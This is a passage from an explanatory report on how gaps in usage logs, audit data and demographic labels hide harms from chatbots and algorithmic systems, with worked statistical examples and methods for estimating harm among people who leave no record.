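Errors that affect a small community can be hidden in a similar way. Suppose 20 conversations are questions about welfare benefits in a minority language, and the chatbot gets half of them wrong. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it puts these with 2,000 English conversations about benefits, where 2% of the answers are wrong. The combined cluster has an error rate of 2.5%, or 50 wrong answers in 2,020 conversations. Splitting the cluster by language would reveal the problem, but Anthropic also suppresses intersections between clusters when they contain too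 few users. A conversation is therefore more likely to appear in the results if many other people had a similar one.

Anthropic's safety staff can see smaller patterns because they switch off Clio's minimum size and final privacy check when they look for people who break the company's rules. They can also trace results to individual accounts. In one case, they found and banned a network of automated accounts that was generating spam. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

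The clusters can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Cluster descriptions also tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations, partly because Claude is instructed to describe harmful behaviour clearly. The company recommends using fixed categories instead of open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, and including a "nothing notable" option in questions about problems.

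### Whose conversations count

Every usage study excludes some conversations before analysis. The table compares OpenAI's regular statistics on ChatGPT, from *Signals individual data* (2026), with Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) and the studies by the three outside groups.

| Study | Stated sample | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Signals, October 2026 | 100,000 messages a month in the first release | Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts | Business accounts and Codex, a coding tool |
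| Anthropic Economic Index, June 2026 | Continuous sampling, plus a survey of about 9,700 users | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API traffic sent directly to Anthropic | API traffic through other companies; survey respondents with fewer than five sessions |
| Outside groups, April–May 2026 | About 250,000 conversations per group | Free, Pro and Max accounts | Team, Enterprise and API customers; Claude Code users who had not agreed to model training |

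The API is the programming interface other companies use to build a model into their own software. Cowork and Claude Code are Anthropic products that often do longer tasks. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, which covers the previous Economic Index, notes that the direct API data are separate from Claude's use through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

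OpenAI's first release covered messages up to December 2025 from accounts with a stated age of 18 or over. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says the sample left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training, and accounts that the company had banned or the user had closed. A teenager who gave a false age could still be counted as an adult. If people are more likely to opt out when they discuss private matters, or to delete a conversation that upset them, the missing conversations will differ from the rest in ways that weighting by age or country cannot correct.

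An earlier OpenAI study analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. It excluded people who used ChatGPT without logging in, as United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* points out. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a monthly sample of 100,000 contains about one message in 750,000. A sample that size is large enough to estimate what share of messages are about writing, but a fault that affected 750,000 messages in a month would probably appear in it about once. OpenAI also adds random noise to the published figures to protect privacy and groups rare work activities under "Other".

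The timing of a sample matters too. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February. The June edition sampled continuously and found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A study of one week in February would have missed any wrong advice Claude gave during that rush.

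Language can be another reason for exclusion. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of emotional use, kept only English conversations. The Signals country rankings leave out places with too little data and places where OpenAI does not operate.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its data understate use at work and in education because they exclude Codex, enterprise and education products. OpenAI publishes separate statistics on organisations. The main problem for monitoring, though, is that employers, insurers and welfare agencies are likely to use business accounts or the API, so data on individual accounts will miss many uses in which AI affects someone other than the user.

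### The 0.15% figure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

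OpenAI first wrote detailed definitions of sensitive conversations, and outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. It then used a detection system to estimate how many users had such a conversation in a week. It separately estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Any detection system makes mistakes. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. If the company simply counted flagged users, the true share would be:

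$$\text{true share} = \text{flagged share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Suppose the system flagged 0.15% of users. If half the flags were correct and the system detected 80% of real cases, the true share would be 0.09%, or about 750,000 people. If 90% of the flags were correct but the system detected only half of real cases, the true share would be 0.27%, or nearly 2.2 million. OpenAI did not publish the precision or recall, or say whether it had adjusted the 0.15% for errors. It warned that small differences in measurement could have a large effect and that the estimate might change significantly.

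Recall could also vary between languages, and speakers whose distress was harder to detect would then seem to need less help. Missed matches in record linkage can cause the same kind of error.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are involved over a year. The annual share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users had these conversations every week, to 7.8%, if different users had them each week.

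The 0.15% figure is the share of people who wrote about suicidal plans or intent, so Mengesha and colleagues could use it to estimate exposure. It doesn't show how many of those people ChatGPT helped or harmed. OpenAI also estimated that undesirable responses to such conversations had fallen by 65%, but it judged the responses against its own definitions of a good reply. When clinicians rated responses on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

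### What is missing from the text

A classifier can only use what people write. Someone who is suicidal but asks ChatGPT only for help with a job application will not count towards the 0.15%. OpenAI has since introduced summaries of relevant context from earlier chats, which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that builds up over several conversations. The summaries could help identify people who hint at their distress, but not people who never mention it. Even explicit content can get the wrong label. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the classifier it uses to block content sometimes underestimates how serious the content is.

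Weakly supported languages are another source of error. United Nations University says that the classifiers in OpenAI's usage study could make mistakes in multilingual conversations. Clio remained accurate across languages in Anthropic's tests, but these used artificial conversations. Real users mix languages, misspell words and use local slang, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio may misinterpret slang and sarcasm. A model that is weak in a language may give worse answers in it and also be worse at detecting its mistakes.

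The log also usually ends before the advice has any effect. Suppose a chatbot drafts an appeal against a benefit decision and the user thanks it. If the appeal fails two months later because the draft left out a required form, the conversation will still look like a success. The user might come back and complain, or they might blame the benefits office instead.

Developers can partly fill this gap by asking users what happened. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* linked answers from a pop-up survey to classifier results for heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Anthropic similarly links its Economic Index survey to usage data. These surveys can cover effects outside the chat, but only for people who use the product.

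### The user and the job applicant

When a recruiter pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot and asks whether to interview the applicant, the log records the recruiter as the user. The applicant may not know about the conversation, and nothing in it shows whether they would have been good at the job. OpenAI's instructions for its work classifier include "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message. The person accused in that complaint could be affected far more than the user who asks for the rewrite.

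Such uses may be common. The Stanford researchers found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in over half of the conversations they studied. They defined this as work that affects others or is hard to undo, so the share that affected another person could be much smaller. A monitor could estimate how often people use Claude for decisions about others by checking each conversation for such a decision, but still would not learn how those decisions turned out.

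Suppose 100 recruiters each use a chatbot to sort 50 applications. It saves time for 90 of the recruiters but leads the group to wrongly reject 250 of the 5,000 applicants. A survey of users would show that 90% benefited. The developer has no way to contact the 250 applicants, and the privacy process would probably remove their names before analysis, so nobody could link the conversations to later employment records. Surveying more recruiters would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not reveal the wrongful rejections.

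Surveys that developers publish can leave out people who stopped using the product. In Anthropic's Economic Index survey, 86% of respondents said AI had made their work faster and 69% said it had improved its quality, but people who tried Claude and gave up on it would often have too few sessions to be included. Only 12% of the linked sample were women, and Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population.

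Respondents were also more worried about other people's jobs than their own. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their job in the next year, but over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs at more than 60%. Those colleagues could take the survey only if they also used Claude regularly. Similarly, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but the analysis left out anyone who sent none in their first 28 days. Growing use is some evidence that users find a product helpful, but developers can learn little from it about the people whose files users paste into the product.

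### Privacy and the companies' reasons

The privacy case for these limits is strong. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 47% of survey respondents had used ChatGPT for health advice and 26.7% for mental health support, despite clear reservations about chatbot privacy. Unusual conversations are also easier to trace to a person. Anthropic's list of possible harms includes someone learning a sensitive fact about the members of a recognisable local congregation. The minimum cluster size protects those members, but it can hide the chatbot's mistakes in their language.

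Anthropic assumes an attacker has access to public records, social media and the most capable AI models. It gave a privacy group at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the outside researchers' results, and the group could not identify anyone. This is good evidence that the published results were safe, but it doesn't show whether weaker protections would have been enough.

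The companies also have other reasons. Tamkin and colleagues say they left out business customers because they were studying individual use. They also acknowledge that developers face competitive pressure not to release usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers from it.

Critics often object that developers control both the data and the questions. Anthropic accepts that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address. In its programme for outside researchers, three groups chose what to study and could publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. But it chose groups it already knew, and found the process slow and expensive.

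The researchers could not read the conversations behind their results, so they had little chance of catching errors. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude conversations.

Developers have good privacy reasons to withhold small clusters, but they can still publish some measures of how much is missing. Anthropic has published the share of clusters that its staff removed or edited during manual review, which was between 1.8% and 3.3% in each study, not counting one question that it removed entirely. Publishing the share of conversations excluded by the minimum cluster size would also help monitors judge how much the results left out. OpenAI could publish the precision and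 recall of its suicide-risk detection for each major language without revealing anything about an individual user.

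## Why algorithmic audits examine what is easy to measure

Developers control what their usage logs contain and who can analyse them. An algorithmic audit lets people who did not build a system test how it behaves. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) defines an audit as an empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) defines it more broadly, as any independent assessment of a specific system that aims to hold someone accountable. The auditor could be an academic, a journalist, a regulator or a firm that the developer hires.

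Some audits avoid legibility bias by design. If an auditor sends a recruitment site 500 invented applications from each of two groups, identical except for the applicants' names, the auditor sees what happens to every application. But this works only for systems that strangers can use. An auditor can't easily test a pension system in Haryana this way, because invented pensioners would need birth records and identity numbers, and making false benefit claims is usually a crime. The auditor of a pension system has to rely on whatever data the agency will share.

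The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easiest. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who drops his keys in the dark but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. Auditors can do something similar when they choose a system because it is accessible, a measure of harm because it is convenient, or groups because someone has already recorded them.

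### Where auditors have looked

Bandy reviewed 62 academic audits published between 2012 and 2020. Thirty examined Google, and Facebook came next with eight. The most common method, used in 30 studies, was to collect data automatically from a website or similar service. Twenty-five audits covered search and four covered criminal justice. Health care, lending and welfare were not among Bandy's eight subject areas. Bandy's search terms may have missed studies that were not labelled as audits. Bandy considers the attention to Google justified because its search engine is so influential.

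The field has grown since then, but much of the imbalance remains. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. The table compares the most common choice in each category with one that auditors rarely or never made.

| | Most common choice | Audits | Rare or absent choice | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Google Search | 67 | Instagram | 2 |
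| Country | United States | 100 | India | 3 or 4 |
| Language | English | 132 | Hindi | 0 |
| Group characteristic | Gender | 38 | Disability | 0 |

Three quarters of the audits examined English, which accounts for only about half of all online content. Some concentration on English makes sense, but Hindi has about 609 million speakers. The audits treated even the common group characteristics fairly crudely. Of the 38 audits that compared genders, 32 used only two categories.

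Urman and colleagues included only platforms that the public can use directly, so lack of access to the systems can't explain this pattern. A researcher in Delhi can test Google's search results as easily as one in Boston. Where researchers work explains some of it, since 96 of the audits had at least one author at an American institution. But 15 had an author at a Swiss institution, and none of those focused on Switzerland. The review covered only English publications. Urman and colleagues also searched in six other languages and found no empirical audits, though an academic database may not be the best place to find work by local journalists or activists.

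Findings about one country may not apply to another even if a platform runs the same algorithm in both. A search engine can select only from the pages available in a language, so an audit of English search results about elections is weak evidence of what a Hindi speaker would find.

Urman and colleagues excluded systems that the public can't use directly, such as police facial recognition, so their review does not show how often academics audit them. Birhane and colleagues reviewed a broader range of work and found 341 relevant academic studies from 2018 to 2022, including some of public services. Only 15 of the abstracts they analysed described what they call ecosystem audits, which look beyond the software to the people and institutions around it. In one of these, researchers held workshops with child welfare workers and with families affected by the algorithms.

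Birhane and colleagues also describe how auditors study open systems in place of closed ones. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so many researchers examine public datasets and try to draw conclusions about the industry. This can work, as when an audit of an open-source image generator found biases that researchers later discovered in similar commercial products. However, an auditor can't assume that a company's private data have the same faults as public datasets.

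Journalists and campaigners sometimes examine what is harder to measure, using interviews, public records requests and data that users donate. Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, helped stop the UK Home Office from using an algorithm that sorted visa applications. Academic audits less often lead to a visible change like this, according to Birhane and colleagues. But legal investigations usually begin with complaints, so they miss many of the people who don't complain.

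### When cost stands in for illness

Auditors with good access to a system can still miss a harm if they measure the wrong thing. Many American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software automatically qualified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for consideration and referred the rest of the top 45% to their doctors.

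The software was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but its score predicted patients' medical costs in the following year. By that standard, it treated Black and white patients almost equally. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor with only the scores and the bills could reasonably have concluded that the software was fair.

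A bill records the care someone received, which can be less than the care they needed. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because their care cost less, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic consideration, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

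To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A new prediction model would probably change the group less than the simulation did, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses in the year in question, which can't be known in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained their own models and tested them on patients they had set aside. Changing only the quantity the model predicted still nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% when it predicted costs to 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

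The researchers were able to find the problem because they had unusually detailed records. They linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results, insurance claims and self-reported race for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. All the patients had insurance and received primary care, and similar records would contain much less about uninsured people. The count of chronic conditions also depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed them, so if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

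A difference between groups can be a misleading measure too. Tomar tested a common correction that sets a different decision threshold for each group in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). On average, the correction reduced the gap in error rates between groups defined by race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but it reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the group with the lowest accuracy. On a measure closer to what the correction tries to optimise, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. An auditor who reported only the gap would have described the correction as an improvement.

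### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and it requires them to publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects applicants by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. Its main statistic, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 does not require tools to meet it.

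For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the gap doesn't prove that most of them broke it. Almost all the audits compared only the groups that the law specifies, so they did not test for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy.

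The law also allows auditors to use a convenient measure in place of the relevant one. When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them directly, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. Employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 510 men and 490 women are above the median. The impact ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity. But if an employer interviews only the top 10%, made up of 150 men and 50 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

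Employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if little or none of the data came from their own hiring. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports, including some with scores from a random number generator.

Despite these problems, some published results were unfavourable. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex.

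Missing group labels made even the reported ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, more applicants lacked this information than had it. The law requires auditors to report the number of such people but leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter. If the tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group, and $x$ other applicants have no label, the group's selection rate must satisfy:

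$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Both limits assume that all the unlabelled applicants belong to the group, with the tool rejecting them all for the lower limit and selecting them all for the upper. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, so the reported impact ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants have no label, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. For a group with only five known members, two of whom were selected, the reported ratio would also be 0.8, but with the same 50 unlabelled applicants it could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.89.

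Gerchick and colleagues used these limits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unlabelled applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range with information they usually already have, because they usually know whether the tool selected each unlabelled applicant. The law does not require them to report this. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 unlabelled applicants in the example, the Black selection rate would be between 40 out of 130 and 60 out of 120. The impact ratio would then be between 0.62 and 1, assuming the white selection rate stayed at 50%.

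The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and auditors often did not report ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, or for American Indians and Alaska Natives. There is a good statistical reason to be careful with tiny samples, but a percentage is a poor way to identify them. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, auditors could leave out a group of 900, which is enough people to measure a selection rate to within about three percentage points.

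One auditor declared that tools had passed its standards even when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

### A fairness test with one protected characteristic

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. The model sends high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assessed whether the model had treated groups fairly between April 2024 and March 2025. It tested only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, which was age.

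Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. The department analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the claimants whom the model had flagged as high risk did so. This caution is understandable because of the risk of nonresponse bias, but the department published no figures by ethnicity. It could have published the response rate and a range like the one Gerchick and colleagues calculated.

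It did test three other characteristics: nationality, whether the claim was from a couple, and whether the claimant reported an illness. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier analysis, from February 2024, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department had used reported illness as a proxy for disability, relationship status for marital status, and nationality for ethnicity. The 2025 assessment states that these measures cannot stand in for any protected characteristic. It is right, because many people from ethnic minorities are UK nationals and many couples are unmarried. But dropping the proxies left the department with fewer protected characteristics it could test. Its most senior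 official, Peter Schofield, had told Parliament in a letter that it was using three and planned to add more from claimants' voluntary answers.

The results for the remaining characteristics were mixed. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to refuse the non-UK nationals it referred. The model also referred people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, yet its referrals for these groups were less likely to be correct. The department decided to retrain the model but concluded that concerns of discrimination were minimal. It pointed out that staff make every final decision, that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests, and that a referral typically delayed a legitimate payment by one day.

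These are reasonable arguments for having the model, but the fairness test also depends on the department's definition of a correct referral, which is one where staff refuse the payment. A genuine claimant refused because they could not find the right documents would therefore count as evidence that the model was working. If people in one group were more likely to lack documents, a higher rate of "correct" referrals could make unfair treatment of that group look justified.

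The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was reassured by confidential information that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But a model can affect groups differently without using group membership as an input, as the department's own results suggest for nationality and the American health software showed for race. Amnesty International argues that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department can't test for ethnic discrimination with the answers it has now, but it could if more claimants responded or if it found another source of ethnicity data.

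### Guessing race from names and addresses

When people have not stated their race, an auditor can estimate it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with data on neighbourhoods. If $r$ is a racial group, $s$ a surname and $g$ a neighbourhood, then:

$$P(r \mid s, g) \propto \frac{P(r \mid s) \times P(r \mid g)}{P(r)}$$

The auditor calculates the right-hand side for each group and scales the results so they add up to 1. The formula assumes that surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race.

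Suppose 15% of a country's people are Black and the rest are white, and 40% of people with a particular surname are Black. Someone with that name would have an 85% chance of being Black in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black, but a 17% chance in one that is 5% Black. An auditor who assigned everyone to their most likely group would classify every Black person with this name in the second neighbourhood as white.

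These mistakes can make a disparity look larger or smaller. Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 Black people and 4,000 white people. Six hundred of the Black applicants live in neighbourhoods where every applicant is Black, and the other 400 live in the same neighbourhoods as the white applicants. Surnames provide no extra information. The auditor can assign each person to the most likely group, or count everyone in the mixed neighbourhoods as 9% Black and 91% white.

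The table shows two possible lenders. The first refuses 30% of applicants from the all-Black neighbourhoods and 10% of everyone else. The second refuses 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, wherever they live.

| What refusals depend on | True gap between Black and white refusal rates | Gap using most likely group | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |
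| Race | 20 points | 18 points | 11 points |

With the first lender, assigning people to one group exaggerates the gap, because it moves the Black applicants with the lowest refusal rate into the white group. Using probabilities gives the correct gap. With the second lender, using probabilities hides almost half of the gap. The auditor can't tell which people in the mixed neighbourhoods are Black, so the method attributes most of the extra refusals to white applicants. A method that works well when disparities come from location can therefore fail when a lender discriminates by race, and the auditor may not know which is happening.

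The method also needs an address, so it is least useful for people who have no fixed home or whose address is out of date. It tends to be less reliable for Black Americans than for Hispanic Americans, because many Black and white Americans share surnames. Names and neighbourhoods are little help in identifying disabled people.

### What the law allows auditors to collect

Asking people directly would avoid these errors, but the law sometimes restricts it. US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so an auditor of car loans would usually have to guess it. For most mortgages, however, lenders have to ask, which is why Dai and colleagues could divide refused mortgage applicants by race, sex and age in their experiment.

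EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. Article 10(5) allows the provider of such a system to process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use them.

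British law lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards. But legal permission is not enough to fill the gaps in the Department for Work and Pensions' data, because claimants can decline to answer. They may have good reasons to do so, and collecting more data about them also reduces their privacy.

### An experiment with hidden labels

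Missing labels could matter less if auditors would recommend the same changes without them. Tomar tested this with US census survey data on four tasks, such as predicting people's income or whether they had a job. For each task, a simulated audit compared an ordinary model with four versions designed to be fairer or more robust, and recommended one of the five.

Tomar hid the race and sex labels of some or all people from the methods that used them, and the recommendation changed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. It changed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, when Tomar kept every label and reran the whole audit. Much of the apparent effect of missing labels could therefore be ordinary instability in the choice of method.

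The results also held when minority groups lost more labels than the largest group. Hiding 20% of labels at random changed 20.1% of recommendations. Hiding all labels changed 60.2%, and this was the only setting that changed more recommendations than a rerun did. But without labels, two of the methods produced exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model. When Tomar counted these three identical options as one, the share of changed recommendations fell to 43.7%.

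This is useful evidence against blaming every changed recommendation on missing labels, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The people in the data stayed the same when Tomar hid labels, while a rerun also drew a different sample of people, which would change some recommendations by itself. Tomar acknowledges that reruns on the same people would have had a lower rate, which some of the tests with missing labels might have exceeded. The experiment also simulated only one way for minorities to lose more labels than others.

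Tomar hid the group labels only from the methods meant to improve the model. The audit still used everyone's true race and sex to measure the gaps between groups and choose a recommendation. The experiment therefore does not show that auditors can measure disparities without them. An employer in New York or a benefits department in London that lacked the labels could not calculate those gaps, so it could not apply most of Tomar's rules for choosing between the methods.

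## Estimating what happened to unrecorded people, and what it costs them

A monitor with incomplete records can adjust them, calculate how wrong they could be, or try to find some of the missing people. The invented example of 10,000 decisions is useful for comparing these approaches because the true rate of wrongful harm is known. The system wrongly harms 7% of people, but the rate in the 5,000 records is 5.4%.

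### Weighting

Weighting makes each record stand for some of the people who left none. If $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the estimated recording probability of person $i$, that person's record gets a weight of $w_i = 1/\hat{\pi}_i$. The estimated harm rate is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum w_i Y_i}{\sum w_i}$$

where the sums cover only people with a record. In the example, each record from the well-recorded group counts for about 1.67 people (8,000/4,800), and each record from the poorly recorded group counts for ten (2,000/200). The 240 recorded harms in the first group become 400, the 30 in the second become 300, and the estimate is again 7%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

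As before, weighting underestimates harm if harm itself makes a record less likely. If harmed members of the poorly recorded group had a 0.05 probability of being recorded and the others still had 0.10, there would be 15 records of harm and 170 without from that group, and the weighted estimate for everyone would be 5.6%. The unweighted estimate would be 5.1%, so weighting removes only about a quarter of the error.

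A monitor can also build a model that predicts harm from people's characteristics and apply it to everyone, including those without a record. *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data* (Meng, 2022) describes "doubly robust" methods, which combine such a model with weighting. They give the right answer on average if either the recording probabilities or the predictions are correct, and the monitor doesn't need to know which. But both the model and the weighting assume that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same known characteristics. If the monitor knows only which group people belong to, a doubly robust estimate would also be 5.6%.

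Weighting by more characteristics, such as whether someone has moved recently, might help, but the Household Pulse survey's vaccination estimate was still very inaccurate after weighting by education and race.

### Bounds and stated limits

A monitor can calculate bounds on the harm rate without assuming anything about the missing people, as researchers do for survey nonresponse and missing group labels. If the system harmed none of the 5,000 unrecorded people, the total is the 270 recorded harms, or 2.7%. If it harmed all of them, the total is 5,270, or 52.7%. Neither extreme is believable, but the width of the range shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions.

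The range narrows quickly if the monitor assumes a limit on how far the harm rate among unrecorded people could differ from the 5.4% among recorded people.

| Assumed harm rate among unrecorded people | Possible harm rate for everyone |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 2.7% to 52.7% |
| Between a third of the recorded rate and three times it | 3.6% to 10.8% |
| Between half the recorded rate and twice it | 4.1% to 8.1% |
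| Between two thirds of the recorded rate and 1.5 times it | 4.5% to 6.8% |
| The same as the recorded rate | 5.4% |

The fourth range is the narrowest apart from the single figure, but it excludes the true rate. The system harmed 430 of the 5,000 unrecorded people, or 8.6%. That is 1.6 times the recorded rate, above the assumed limit of 1.5 times. No one could detect this error from the 5,000 records.

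The same limit is easier to defend when applied within each group, because the monitor then needs to assume only that unrecorded people resemble recorded people in the same group. Applying a limit of 1.5 this way gives a range of 5.6% to 9.2%, which includes the true rate.

Evidence from an earlier study can also supply a limit. In an example from Meng, 60% of the people in a dataset have some characteristic. In a previous survey, people with the characteristic were 1.5 times as likely to respond as people without it, so the analyst feels comfortable assuming that the ratio, $r$, is now between 1.2 and 1.8. If $p^*$ is the share in the data and $p$ is the true share, then:

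$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{r} \times \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

This puts the true share between 45% and 56%. The analyst can conclude that 60% is too high without knowing $r$ exactly. Similarly, if a monitor of the 10,000 decisions had reason to think harmed people were between half as likely and just as likely as others to leave a record, the monitor could put the harm rate between 5.4% and 10.2%.

Meng uses the range for $r$ to decide how many records to discard. If the analyst randomly discards 30% of the people with the characteristic, their share of the remaining data falls from 60% to 51%. For every $r$ from 1.2 to 1.8, 51% is at least as close to the true share as 60% is. Deleting these records can improve the estimate because the dataset overrepresents people with the characteristic.

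### Following up a random sample

Assumptions matter less if the monitor finds out what happened to some of the missing people. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, traces the standard method to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who published it in 1946. They proposed mailing a questionnaire first, then sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Interviews cost much more than letters, so it makes sense to interview only a sample.

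For the 10,000 decisions, suppose the monitor picks 500 of the 5,000 unrecorded people at random and manages to reach them all. About 43 of them (8.6%) would turn out to have been harmed. If $\hat{q}$ is the harm rate in the follow-up sample, the estimate for everyone is:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{270 + 5{,}000 \times \hat{q}}{10{,}000}$$

With $\hat{q}$ at 8.6%, this gives 7.0%. The only source of random error is the follow-up, so the standard error is half that of $\hat{q}$, or about 0.6 points:

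$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.086 \times 0.914}{500} \times \left(1 - \frac{500}{5{,}000}\right)} \approx 0.006$$

Before the follow-up, the 5,000 records were about as informative as a random sample of 250 decisions. Following up 500 more people raises the equivalent sample size to about 1,550. The method also works when harmed people are less likely to leave a record, because the monitor chooses the 500 at random and doesn't have to know why records are missing.

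Survey organisations still use this method. The 2004 General Social Survey in the United States followed up a sample of nonrespondents. The Canadian Social Survey limited its follow-up telephone calls to a random sample in two rounds (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*).

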